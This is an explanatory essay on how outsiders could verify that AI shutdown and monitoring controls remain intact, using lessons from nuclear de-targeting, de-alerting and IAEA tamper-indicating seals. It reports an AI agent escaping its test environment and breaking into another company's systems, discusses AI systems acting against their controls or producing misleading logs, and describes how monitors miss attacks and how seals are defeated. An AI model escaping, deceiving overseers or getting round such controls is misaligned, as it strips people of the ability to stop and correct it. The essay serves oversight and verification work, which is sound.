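# Verifying that AI shutdown controls remain intact, with lessons from nuclear arms control

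## What would be verified, by whom and against whom

Verifying an AI shutdown control means giving an outsider good grounds to believe that people can still stop an AI system. A shutdown control is any mechanism in the software, network, chips or power supply that can stop the system or cut it off. A monitoring control is any mechanism that records or checks what the system does, so that people know when to stop it. People have little reason to use a shutdown control if monitoring never alerts them to a problem, so a check on one kind of control usually has to cover the other as well.

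If a company shows a regulator that it can halt its AI within a minute, the regulator still needs a way to know whether this is true a month later, because by then engineers will have updated the software and may have moved the AI to other machines. In arms control terms, the company is the host, the state or company whose site or equipment is inspected, and the regulator is the inspector, the outside party that wants assurance. AI researchers often call these two roles "prover" and "verifier".

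Members of the US Congress ran into this problem in 2026. In July an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions and asked for the logs. The company told Casar and fellow Democrat Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It did not send the logs, so the lawmakers had no record to check that description against. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient.

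### Where a shutdown control can sit

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that no single switch turns off a large AI system, because the strongest systems run across many computers at once. In practice, a kill switch is a set of controls at different points, with different people in charge of them.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort these points into intervention levels, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has the technical means to carry out a shutdown order, whether or not they developed the AI. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. On a network, for example, an operator can block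 one internet address or sever the links between many, and in a data centre someone can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions do more collateral damage. An inspector needs to establish who owns each switch first, because an AI developer cannot vouch for one that belongs to its landlord or internet carrier.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges similar measures in order of escalation. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive measure.

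| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the AI | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; withdrawal of credentials such as passwords and access tokens | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
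| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of a shared data centre | One missed path is enough to defeat it; the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
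| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Commercial products already exist for the second rung. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. It controls access but leaves the model itself running, and it works only on accounts the operator knows about.

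The Brown ladder has no rung for chips, but other proposals put controls on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips among its measures for data centres. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that a chip should operate only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, a chip that needs a valid licence to run. According to Axios, the think tank said that versions of the technology exist but that manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them.

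Nitzberg's design is fail-closed, meaning that removing or breaking the control stops the system, much as some lawnmowers cut out when the user lets go of the handle. This should help an inspector, because the outage reveals that the control has been removed. There is no outage, however, if someone can counterfeit the message the system needs to keep running.

Cutting the power needs no cooperation from software, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that it is at best a weak backstop. They report two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. 10/12 Industry Report's *The grid's new threat*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, describes two incidents in Virginia in which high-voltage lines malfunctioned and clusters of data centres switched abruptly to backup supplies, taking thousands of megawatts of demand off the grid. Quartz (2026) reports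 that every facility in Fairfax County switched to its generators, and that the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent blackouts elsewhere. Data centre owners buy backup equipment so that a power cut will not stop their computers. An inspector who wants to count the grid connection as a shutdown control therefore has to examine the generators, the batteries and the switches that connect them.

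Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the obstacle in the Brown paper as mainly legal, because US electricity rules do not provide for a sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site and a court order might come too late. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and amounts to unplugging a cable, but he has in mind a company that controls its own servers and wants them off. Colgan and colleagues ask what a government could do when the company will not or cannot act.

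### What developers say they are building

OpenAI has published more detail than most. The process it described after the July incident still relies on people. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems.

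OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks AI work across the company's research computers and can stop it. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including agents running during training and evaluation. Output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The design is fail-closed, so output also halts if Control Room goes down. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place in an environment without internet access, and work stops without a human decision if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

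These statements are specific enough that an inspector could turn most of them into tests. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop, so if the earlier rule still applies, a stop could come half an hour after the first alert and still meet both standards. Control Room also covers research infrastructure, so its figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI could stop the models that serve the public.

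### How a control stops protecting, and who might be responsible

A control that worked in March can fail to protect anyone in April for several reasons, which leave different traces.

- Someone removes it. A software update drops the stop command, or a technician takes out a cut-off switch while replacing equipment. A returning inspector who knows what to look for finds a gap.
- Someone bypasses it. The switch is still there and still works, but a second cable carries traffic around it. Looking at the switch reveals nothing; the inspector has to know every path.
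- Someone weakens its settings. The threshold for an alert goes up, or a 30-minute limit becomes three hours. All the equipment is in place and every part of it functions.
- The control stays exactly as it was while copies of the AI run beyond its reach.

The last of these is the hardest to see from inside the inspected building, and it need not involve any concealment. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a developer that licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted model, so the developer's own stop button could pass every test and have no effect on that copy. Concealed cases are called undeclared computing, which means AI work on hardware, or of a kind, that the host has not disclosed to the inspector.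 Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the places that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the places that could have produced it.

The host's management is the first suspect, and its motives can be ordinary business ones. Shutting down an AI service disrupts operations and puts the host at a competitive disadvantage, and Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where one is easy to build. Managers who never expect to use a control may let it decay, or loosen a setting that keeps interrupting customers.

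An insider is someone with legitimate access who acts without the management's approval, such as a saboteur or a tired engineer who silences an alarm that has gone off falsely three nights in a row. An intruder, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, has no legitimate access. The AI system may also act against the controls on it, a possibility that Colgan and colleagues treat as a central part of the problem.

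How far an inspector can rely on the host depends on which of these adversaries the inspection is meant to guard against. If the concern is insiders, intruders or the AI system, the host is a potential victim and has reason to help by sharing records and welcoming outside checks. But everything the host supplies, including those records, is suspect if the concern is management, so an inspection designed for a cooperative host will fail against a dishonest one. Evidence that a dishonest management could not forge will often hold up against a dishonest employee too, though the host will find it more intrusive and more expensive to provide.

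The inspector could be a government agency, a treaty organisation or a private evaluator. The shutdown bills and orders of 2026 would give some officials a role, but Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Private evaluators have begun this kind of work. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Anthropic has patched some of them. CSET lists how to evaluate and verify an intervention among the questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to answer.

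### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement "Our AI can be stopped" combines three claims: the control exists, it works when used, and nobody has altered it since the last check.

For the first, an inspector can read design documents and look at the equipment. This evidence is the easiest to gather but also the weakest, because a bypassed switch looks the same as a working one.

To test the second claim, someone has to order the AI to shut down, and the inspector has to see whether it stops and how long that takes. For a monitoring control, someone stages the kind of misbehaviour it should catch. The useful measure is detection probability, which in verification means the chance that an inspection reveals tampering that has taken place. If ticket inspectors board one tram in ten, a passenger without a ticket has a one-in-ten chance of meeting them on any ride.

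Varying an inspection does more good than repeating it, because the same test can miss the same violations every time. Anthropic ran each of 40 simulated attacks ten times against its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped every time and only eight were caught every time. If each attack had had an independent 50 per cent chance of being caught in each trial, the chance of one escaping all ten would have been 1 in 1,024, and probably none of the 40 would have done so. Twenty escaped all ten, so the misses were systematic. The monitoring consistently missed certain attacks, and running it again did not help. An inspector who repeats one test every month can expect the same problem.

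Even a perfect test describes only the day on which it took place. The third claim, that nothing has changed since, needs evidence about the time when the inspector was away. Arms control has the most to offer here, and much of its vocabulary belongs to this problem:

- A tamper-indicating device shows that interference took place and does not try to prevent it. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is one. Anybody can tear it, but the next person will see the tear.
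- Containment and surveillance combines seals and barriers that enclose an item with cameras and sensors that watch it. A jeweller who locks a ring in a glass case and points a camera at the case is using both.
- Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that nothing relevant changed between two inspections. Election observers have it if they keep a sealed ballot box in sight from the close of voting to the count. If they lose sight of it for an hour, they can examine the box again but cannot get the hour back.

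AI hardware adds another tool, attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. Some banking apps use a similar report to avoid running on phones with a modified operating system. Attestation could reveal that the stop command is missing from the software, but it would not detect a second cable or a copy of the model in another building.

### Why the comparison is with nuclear inspection

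*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why nuclear arms control is the natural source of precedents. Both fields would restrict companies as well as governments, and both face well-resourced cheats. Both also involve dual-use equipment. A country with nuclear power stations legitimately owns material and machinery that could help it make bombs. Similarly, a data centre can run harmless or dangerous services on the same chips. Because owning the equipment doesn't prove a violation, the inspector has to find out how the host is using it.

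In both nuclear and AI inspections, each side also has secrets to protect. The host of a nuclear inspection wants to protect warhead designs, and an AI company wants to protect its models and its customers' data. Inspectors may not want to reveal everything they know, some of which comes from national intelligence agencies. One solution is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret but releases only an agreed result, such as yes or no. For example, a scanner at the door of a bar could read an identity card and show a green light without displaying the date of birth.

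Both sides then have to trust the scanner. Certification assures the host that inspection equipment will not leak the host's secrets. Authentication assures the inspector that equipment or data are genuine and unaltered. These aims conflict, because the longer the host spends alone with a device checking for leaks, the more the inspector has to worry about tampering.

Baker reads the nuclear record as fairly encouraging. The strongest widely used system for each type of agreement (nonproliferation, limits on US and Russian arsenals, test bans) has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system in response. Inspections of AI shutdown controls could likewise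 miss dangerous activity that goes on somewhere else while the controls stay intact.

From this history, Baker concludes that verifying AI treaties could become about as difficult as verifying nuclear ones if engineers and governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with gaps they could close quickly once there was political will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles.

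The conclusion only partly applies to shutdown controls. Baker deals with training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. A shutdown control also has to cover models in use, which can run in smaller and less conspicuous places. Nuclear inspectors can find uranium and plutonium with instruments because both are rare and give off radiation, but a copied model file is neither rare nor radioactive. Nuclear verification also mostly keeps track of materials, missiles and bombers, and an inventory cannot establish whether a shutdown mechanism would work if someone used it.

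States accept considerable cost and inconvenience from nuclear inspections. Baker expected them to accept less for AI, because AI security was a fairly low priority in 2023, but thought the gap might narrow as the risks became more pressing. There are signs that it has. Hall describes how, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress and the heads of rival companies quickly backed the call. But supporting a slowdown in public is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors to a data centre, which brings interruptions and puts trade secrets at risk. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres used for large-scale AI development would directly cost about the same as nonproliferation inspections or less. If governments are willing to pay only a fraction of that, methods that need few visits and little special equipment will be more likely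 to be adopted, even where nuclear inspectors would have insisted on more.

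## The 1994 missile de-targeting pledge, a setting nobody could check

On 14 January 1994, at a summit in Moscow, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side had any way to check the other's compliance, so the agreement required no inspection visits or special equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* (1998) reproduces the main clause, which gave both militaries until 30 May to comply.

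The pledge concerned a computer setting. Each missile's weapon system stored several possible targets, and until then US crews had routinely selected a target from the war plans. A White House (1994) statement from the summit described de-targeting as "changing weapon-system control settings". Three of the four US missile types would hold no targeting information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews would set it to an area of ocean. The White House offered only Russia's assurance that the measures for Russian missiles were comparable.

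### Why nobody could check it

Crews could undo the change within seconds or minutes. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that missile commanders could reload target coordinates within seconds. General Igor Sergeyev, a former head of Russia's missile forces who became defence minister, told CBS News that it would take minutes for most missiles (transcript in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, House of Representatives floor debate, 1997). Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, also estimated minutes, although they opposed most of Blair and colleagues' proposals.

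The setting did not even protect against accidents. According to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile that took off with no target loaded would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, nevertheless claimed in October 1996 that de-targeting had eliminated the risk to the United States from an accidental launch.

Sergeyev told CBS that the two countries had no verification system and relied on "total confidence to one another". In the House debate, Representative Curt Weldon complained that Clinton had assured the public at least 130 times that Russian missiles were no longer pointed at the United States. He wanted the president to certify whether the United States could verify this by technical means, and said the Defense Department had already reported that it could not. Ron Dellums, who spoke against the amendment, objected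 to its wording but agreed that nobody could verify the claim.

A silo looks the same from a satellite whichever target the computer holds, so an outsider would have needed access to the guidance system to check the setting. Even then, an inspector would have learned only what the setting was at that moment, and the crew could have restored the old target before the inspector left the base.

The pledge still had some political value. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* predicted that it would affect strategic planning, while acknowledging that some observers considered it purely symbolic. Russia reached similar agreements with Britain and China later in 1994, according to Podvig, an arms control researcher writing in 2006. When Yeltsin extended the pledge to NATO countries in 1997, an interpreter told the US delegation that the weapons would have their warheads removed. Minnesota Daily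 reported that startled officials rushed to find out more and learned that Yeltsin had only promised not to aim the weapons.

### Measures that take work to undo

The United States had already taken more substantial steps in September 1991, as the Soviet Union began to break up. President George H. W. Bush stood down the bombers that had been ready to take off within minutes, and air force personnel unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines off alert. According to Blair and colleagues, this took only a few days. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated.

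Bailey and Barish report that crews took a few days to remove control panels from the Minuteman II launch centres and install safety switches. The crews then took out the warheads and missiles, and by the end of 1997 they had destroyed the last silo. But these missiles were already due for destruction under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), so the air force lost nothing it planned to keep. This makes the 1991 case a weaker precedent for weapons, or computers, that their owner still wants to use.

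Blair and colleagues proposed similar steps for missiles still in service. To prevent a war by mistake, they wanted to increase the time needed to prepare a weapon for launch, which they called de-alerting. In January 1995, Russian radar crews had picked up a research rocket launched from Norway, and officers took about eight minutes to establish that it was no threat.

The table compares de-targeting with physical measures. Its estimates come from Blair and colleagues; Bailey and Barish; Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces*; and Karas's (2001) Sandia National Laboratories study, *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*.

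| Measure | What it takes to reverse | How an outsider could check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target setting | A computer command; seconds to minutes | No known way | Nothing changes outside the computer |
| Pin open the switch that lets the engine ignite | A crew visits each silo; hours to about a day | On-site inspection | A hidden backup system |
| Remove the guidance battery or another vital part | A crew reinstalls it; hours, or at most days | Inspection of a sample of missiles, sensors on silo doors | A spare or duplicate part |
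| Immobilise the silo lid | Heavy equipment; probably hours per silo | Inspection of a sample of silos | Fake obstructions, or explosives to clear real ones |
| Store warheads away from missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for a large force | Satellites, inspection of a sample of missiles | Undeclared spare warheads |
| Keep submarines at sea on lower alert | The crew prepares the launch tubes; about 18 hours | No simple way | Nobody outside can see the work |

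The land-based measures suggest that a state of readiness becomes verifiable when reversing it takes visible physical work and time. If an inspector checks once a day, a crew can change a target setting just after the check and launch a minute later. But if the crew needs two weeks to put the warheads back, the inspector has about 14 chances to notice, and the other government has time to react.

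Time also helps when inspectors can check only a sample. Karas points out that the number of inspections needed depends on how many secretly rearmed missiles a government wants to detect, how soon and with what confidence. If a country had rearmed 10 of its 500 missiles, an inspector who examined 10 at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had rearmed 100, the chance would be about 89 per cent. Rearming that many would take weeks or months, so the inspector could repeat the check before the country had finished.

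Lengthening the time needed to launch is not enough if the other side cannot verify it. About half of the US submarines at sea in 1997 were on a lower alert, and their crews needed roughly 18 hours to reach full readiness, partly because they had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes. Russia could not see whether they had removed the plates. Blair and colleagues admitted that neither country could determine the status of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements.

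The estimates also assume that the host has no shortcut. Karas warns that one side might not know whether a missing component had a backup unless the other disclosed detailed missile designs. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals to show that nobody had replaced a removed part, but a seal on one part would not reveal a duplicate. For the same reason, Karas sees little benefit in guarding the stored warheads. A host could fit spare warheads from elsewhere, so inspectors would have to examine the missiles anyway.

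Bailey and Barish go further and say that verifying safety switches and removed batteries is virtually impossible, even under constant surveillance. Their argument is more convincing for small parts than for warheads, since they accept that putting warheads back on missiles would normally be observable, although they think a determined host country could develop a secret procedure. Blair agrees that the deepest measures are the easiest to verify but adds that verification also matters more for them, because once both countries have locked their warheads in a few depots, a handful of hidden weapons could threaten an entire stockpile.

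### The danger of a race to re-arm

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Bailey and Barish argue that weapons that cannot fire promptly invite a surprise attack more than weapons that can. Each side would also practise restoring its weapons faster than the other, and in a confrontation neither would know whether an opponent restoring its weapons meant to launch them. A government might even delay re-arming for fear of looking aggressive, and leave itself exposed. Part of the problem is that work an inspector can observe can also alarm a rival.

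Blair replies that the existing arrangements already encourage such a race, since both countries would rush to ready the rest of their forces in a crisis. One of his schemes could reduce the danger by keeping 225 missiles in silos without their warheads, which would be stored in 225 neighboring silos. Spreading the weapons out would make them hard to destroy in a single attack, and reassembling the missiles would take days to weeks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on nuclear and AI risks, offers a simpler argument that a country that gives up launching on warning has no reason to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, so there is no race.

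These replies work if each country is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The United States had submarines for this purpose, but in 1997 Russia typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Karas found no measure that convincingly met all the tests of visibility, cost, survivability and equal re-arming times, though several looked promising for missiles already due for elimination.

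Podvig would avoid the race by de-alerting in secret, since a missile that cannot launch is safe from accidents whether or not the other side knows. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) had reported an objection to an earlier version of this idea: suspicion is the greater danger, because a government might mistake unrelated activity for re-arming, and openness would give it some reassurance. An AI company's cut-off can likewise protect the public without an inspector knowing about it, but a regulator or rival that has to rely on the cut-off needs evidence.

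### What physical measurement can reach

In their June 2026 position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz question how much of this experience transfers to AI. They argue that arms control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently confirm against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent.

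Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz call the two externally identical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says only that they had identical first stages. In either case, inspectors needed more than a visual check, so they used a neutron detector. The missiles' different warhead configurations gave them different neutron signatures.

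No instrument can similarly show whether an AI model will do something harmful. Fujimoto and Benz say that interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's internal workings in terms people can understand, have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They cite simulations in which language models playing national decision-makers escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. They also imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless security logs while its actual reasoning leads towards a first strike.

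All of this concerns what a model will do. Checking whether a circuit breaker cuts the power to a row of servers is different, because an inspector can open the breaker and measure the current. Fujimoto and Benz themselves regard computing power as measurable, and propose tamper-resistant safeguards and infrastructure to monitor its use in military AI.

Their argument does apply to many monitoring controls, because a model might produce reassuring logs while doing something else. It also applies to any shutdown control that needs the model's cooperation, such as an instruction to stop work.

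### A software flag and a separate cut-off

A configuration flag is a line in a settings file that turns a feature on or off. If one flag can disable a shutdown control, an inspector faces the same problem as in 1994, because an engineer can switch the control off in seconds and back on before the next visit. The inspector should also ask whether the system could restart with the control off after a crash, much as the Russian missile returned to its wartime target.

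A physically separate cut-off, on a circuit that the AI system's software cannot reach, is more like a removed missile part. To defeat it, someone has to rewire the power supply or build a bypass, which takes time and leaves evidence. A fail-closed control can offer similar protection, but if the fail-closed rule is a line of software, an engineer may be able to delete it as easily as any other setting. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's Control Room and to chips that need a renewed licence to run. An inspector would want to know how quickly someone could defeat each control and restore it afterwards. If that takes two days of electrical work, a daily check might be enough, but if it takes ten seconds, only continuous and trustworthy recording would be enough.

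The crisis objection is weaker for an AI service than for missiles. A missile with a part removed can't be used until the part is put back, so a measure that is slow to reverse also delays the missile's return to service. A data centre's cut-off can be slow to remove but quick to reset after a false alarm. The objection would return if rival states agreed to halt their AI systems and each feared that the other would restart first.

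In other respects, inspecting a data centre is harder than inspecting a missile silo. A de-alerted missile sits idle, so a crew with tools at the silo is suspicious, whereas data centre technicians routinely open cabinets and move cables. A missile with a missing part also stays in its silo, but an AI system with a broken cut-off keeps running normally unless it is designed to fail closed, so its users have no reason to notice the fault.

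## Tamper-indicating seals

An engineer could open an electrical cabinet, wire a bypass around the cut-off switch and shut the door, and an inspector who came days later might notice nothing. A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show that the door has been opened. The usual kind is a loop of wire that passes through the door's fastening and ends inside a small numbered device. Opening the door should break the loop, and the inspector can later check whether the same device is still there and intact.

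A seal records entry but, unlike a lock, does not prevent it (Johnston, 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Roger Johnston headed the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the team has tested hundreds of seals. A seal's inability to prevent entry is sometimes useful on safety equipment, because a technician can break a seal, like the plastic tag on a fire extinguisher, in an emergency and explain afterwards.

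The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, critical equipment and its own instruments. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) summarises a verification agreement under which the agency may apply seals only if its detailed arrangements with the state provide for them. Data centre inspectors would probably also have to negotiate where they could place seals before their first visit.

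A host can also break a seal openly. Iran removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006, and the reactions depended little on how much monitoring the agency lost. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, by the anthropologist Weichselbraun, compares the episodes. In 2004 the agency reported that it could not monitor some centrifuge work effectively without the seals, but this caused no great outcry. In August 2005 workers cut the seals at a uranium plant in Isfahan while the agency's surveillance continued. By then the seals were part of a deal with Britain, France and Germany, and the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance the next month. After the third removal the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. A regulator who wants a broken seal to have predictable consequences would need to agree on them with the host beforehand.

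### The life of a metal seal

The IAEA's standard seal since the 1960s has been a metal button about two centimetres across. Weichselbraun, who worked as an intern in the agency's training section, followed it from manufacture to final examination:

1. A manufacturer in the United States makes the copper-coloured cap and stamps it with the letters IAEA and a six-digit serial number. A brass-coloured disc forms the other half.
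2. At a laboratory south of Vienna, technicians punch two holes in the disc, drop molten solder into the cap and scratch it by hand as it hardens. These scratches are the seal's signature, and nobody can see them once the seal is closed.
3. A secure suitcase carries 500 seals a week to headquarters. Technicians photograph both sides of each half, save the pictures in a database and store each seal in its own sealed packet. One suitcase usually takes them three days.
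4. At the nuclear site, an inspector threads wire through the item's fastening and the two holes, ties a triple square knot and snaps the cap shut over it.
5. The inspector writes down the serial number and the seal's location.
6. The seal stays in place for up to three years. When an inspector returns, the visible check covers the wire and the enclosure it secures.
7. The inspector cuts the wire, takes the seal away and usually fits a new one.
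8. In Vienna, technicians decontaminate the seal, cut it open, compare the scratches with the photographs and look for signs of tampering. The inspector waits for their findings before writing to the state.

The technicians also examine the knot, and a badly tied one has its own error code. Trainers make new inspectors practise tying it at a desk, then warn them that they will have to do it in gloves and a hard hat, while hot and tired.

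A seal costs the agency up to $40, including $3 for materials. Most of the money pays for the administration that lets a technician confirm, three years later, that a seal is the one the inspector attached to a particular door. A wrong serial number on the form can prevent that confirmation.

### Faster ways to read a seal

The metal seal's main practical drawback is that inspectors must destroy it and take it back to the agency to check it fully for tampering. The agency has other seals that can be checked on site.

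The COBRA seal uses a cable with many optical strands. Closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random, so a light shone through the cable produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at the next visit, then compares the two photographs. According to an IAEA brochure, inspectors usually fit COBRA seals alongside metal ones for extra reliability.

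An electronic seal continuously monitors a fibre-optic loop and records the date and time of each opening and closing. An inspector can compare this log with the host's maintenance records. An opening at 3 a.m. would need an explanation if the records showed no repair that night. However, the seal needs power, and the inspector has to trust its electronics as well as its casing.

The newest design is the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. Wagman writes in *Small device, big effect* that it needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. When fitting the seal, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader, which compares them with new photographs at a later visit. According to the IAEA, the reader also logs who fitted the seal, where and when, details that inspectors used to record by hand.

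| Seal | Where the check takes place | Number a year | When the inspector has a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Laboratory in Vienna | More than 15,000 in 2020; Weichselbraun gives about 22,000 | After the trip home and the laboratory examination |
| COBRA fibre-optic | On site | About 2,000 | During the visit |
| Electronic | On site, or remotely if the seal has a connection | About 2,000 around 2006 | During the visit, or sooner with a connection |
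| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | On site | Gradually replacing the metal cap | During the visit |

A seal that an inspector can read on site doesn't have to be sent to Vienna, but it still reveals tampering only at the next inspection. If inspections are a year apart and someone opens a cabinet the day after one, the tampering could go unnoticed for almost a year. That delay may be acceptable for a vault of spent fuel. For a cut-off that people might need within the hour, only a seal that sends an alert when someone opens it would give a warning in time.

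### Johnston's team against the seals

Defeating a seal means opening it and leaving it looking untouched. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported that their team had learned how to defeat all 94 seal designs it studied. Some were commercial and some were developed by the US government, and most were in widespread use. Johnston and Garcia were concerned with protecting computers and stored data, so their result bears directly on data centres.

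The attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second on average, although the researchers had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to beat. At that rate, spending $100 more per seal would add less than two minutes.

The team later published a more thorough analysis of 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002). By 2008 the programme had moved to Argonne National Laboratory and the total had risen to 244 seals, with prices that varied by a factor of 10,000. About 19 per cent of them, or roughly 46 designs, have a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

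These times are for one well-practised person working alone with simple methods. They exclude time spent practising, and a real seal may also have a guard or camera nearby. But an employee of the inspected company could have plenty of time to practise and might have a legitimate reason to be at the cabinet. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues wrote that nuclear security needs to take the insider threat more seriously. They also called for adversarial testing, in which people look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

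Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, advises that no seal is best for every situation, that any seal can be defeated, and that manufacturers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. The right choice depends on the adversary, the staff, the door and the time available. The Argonne team put most weight on the procedures for buying, storing, fitting, inspecting and disposing of seals, and on training the people who carry them out. In a passage that Weichselbraun quotes, the team argued that a modest seal used with good procedures can provide excellent security, while a sophisticated one used badly "may be worse than useless" if people trust it naively.

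AI inspection planners would likely detect more tampering by paying for a second day of training, or for more time to examine each seal, than by buying a more expensive device.

A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) suggested "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information and erase it when someone opens them. If an inspector finds the information missing, the seal has been opened. To hide the intrusion, the intruder would have to recreate the erased information. The principle resembles a fail-closed shutdown control, because interfering with either one makes something disappear.

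### How the IAEA and the laboratories responded

Inspectors cannot tell from a clean record whether a seal was never attacked or was attacked successfully, because, as Johnston points out, a defeated seal is by definition one that nobody detects. IAEA technicians nevertheless told Weichselbraun that the metal seal was robust because nobody had yet defeated it. That seal has also been in service for decades, although seal specialists generally retire a design after a few years because the chance of a defeat grows with time.

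The Los Alamos results don't settle the matter against the IAEA either. An inspector glancing at a seal on a cargo container has a much less demanding task than a technician who cuts the seal open and compares it with photographs. A blind trial would provide better evidence about the agency's system than either argument. Someone would slip expertly tampered seals among those returning to Vienna and count how many the technicians caught. This would give a detection probability for the whole procedure, including the effects of technician fatigue.

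The agency has since changed its equipment, mainly to get results faster. In 2020, the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* set out a public request for new materials and methods, including ways to make tampering more obvious and to check a seal without breaking it. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) described the agency's own work on a replacement. Nuclear Engineering International has reported on the search for alternatives at Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory.

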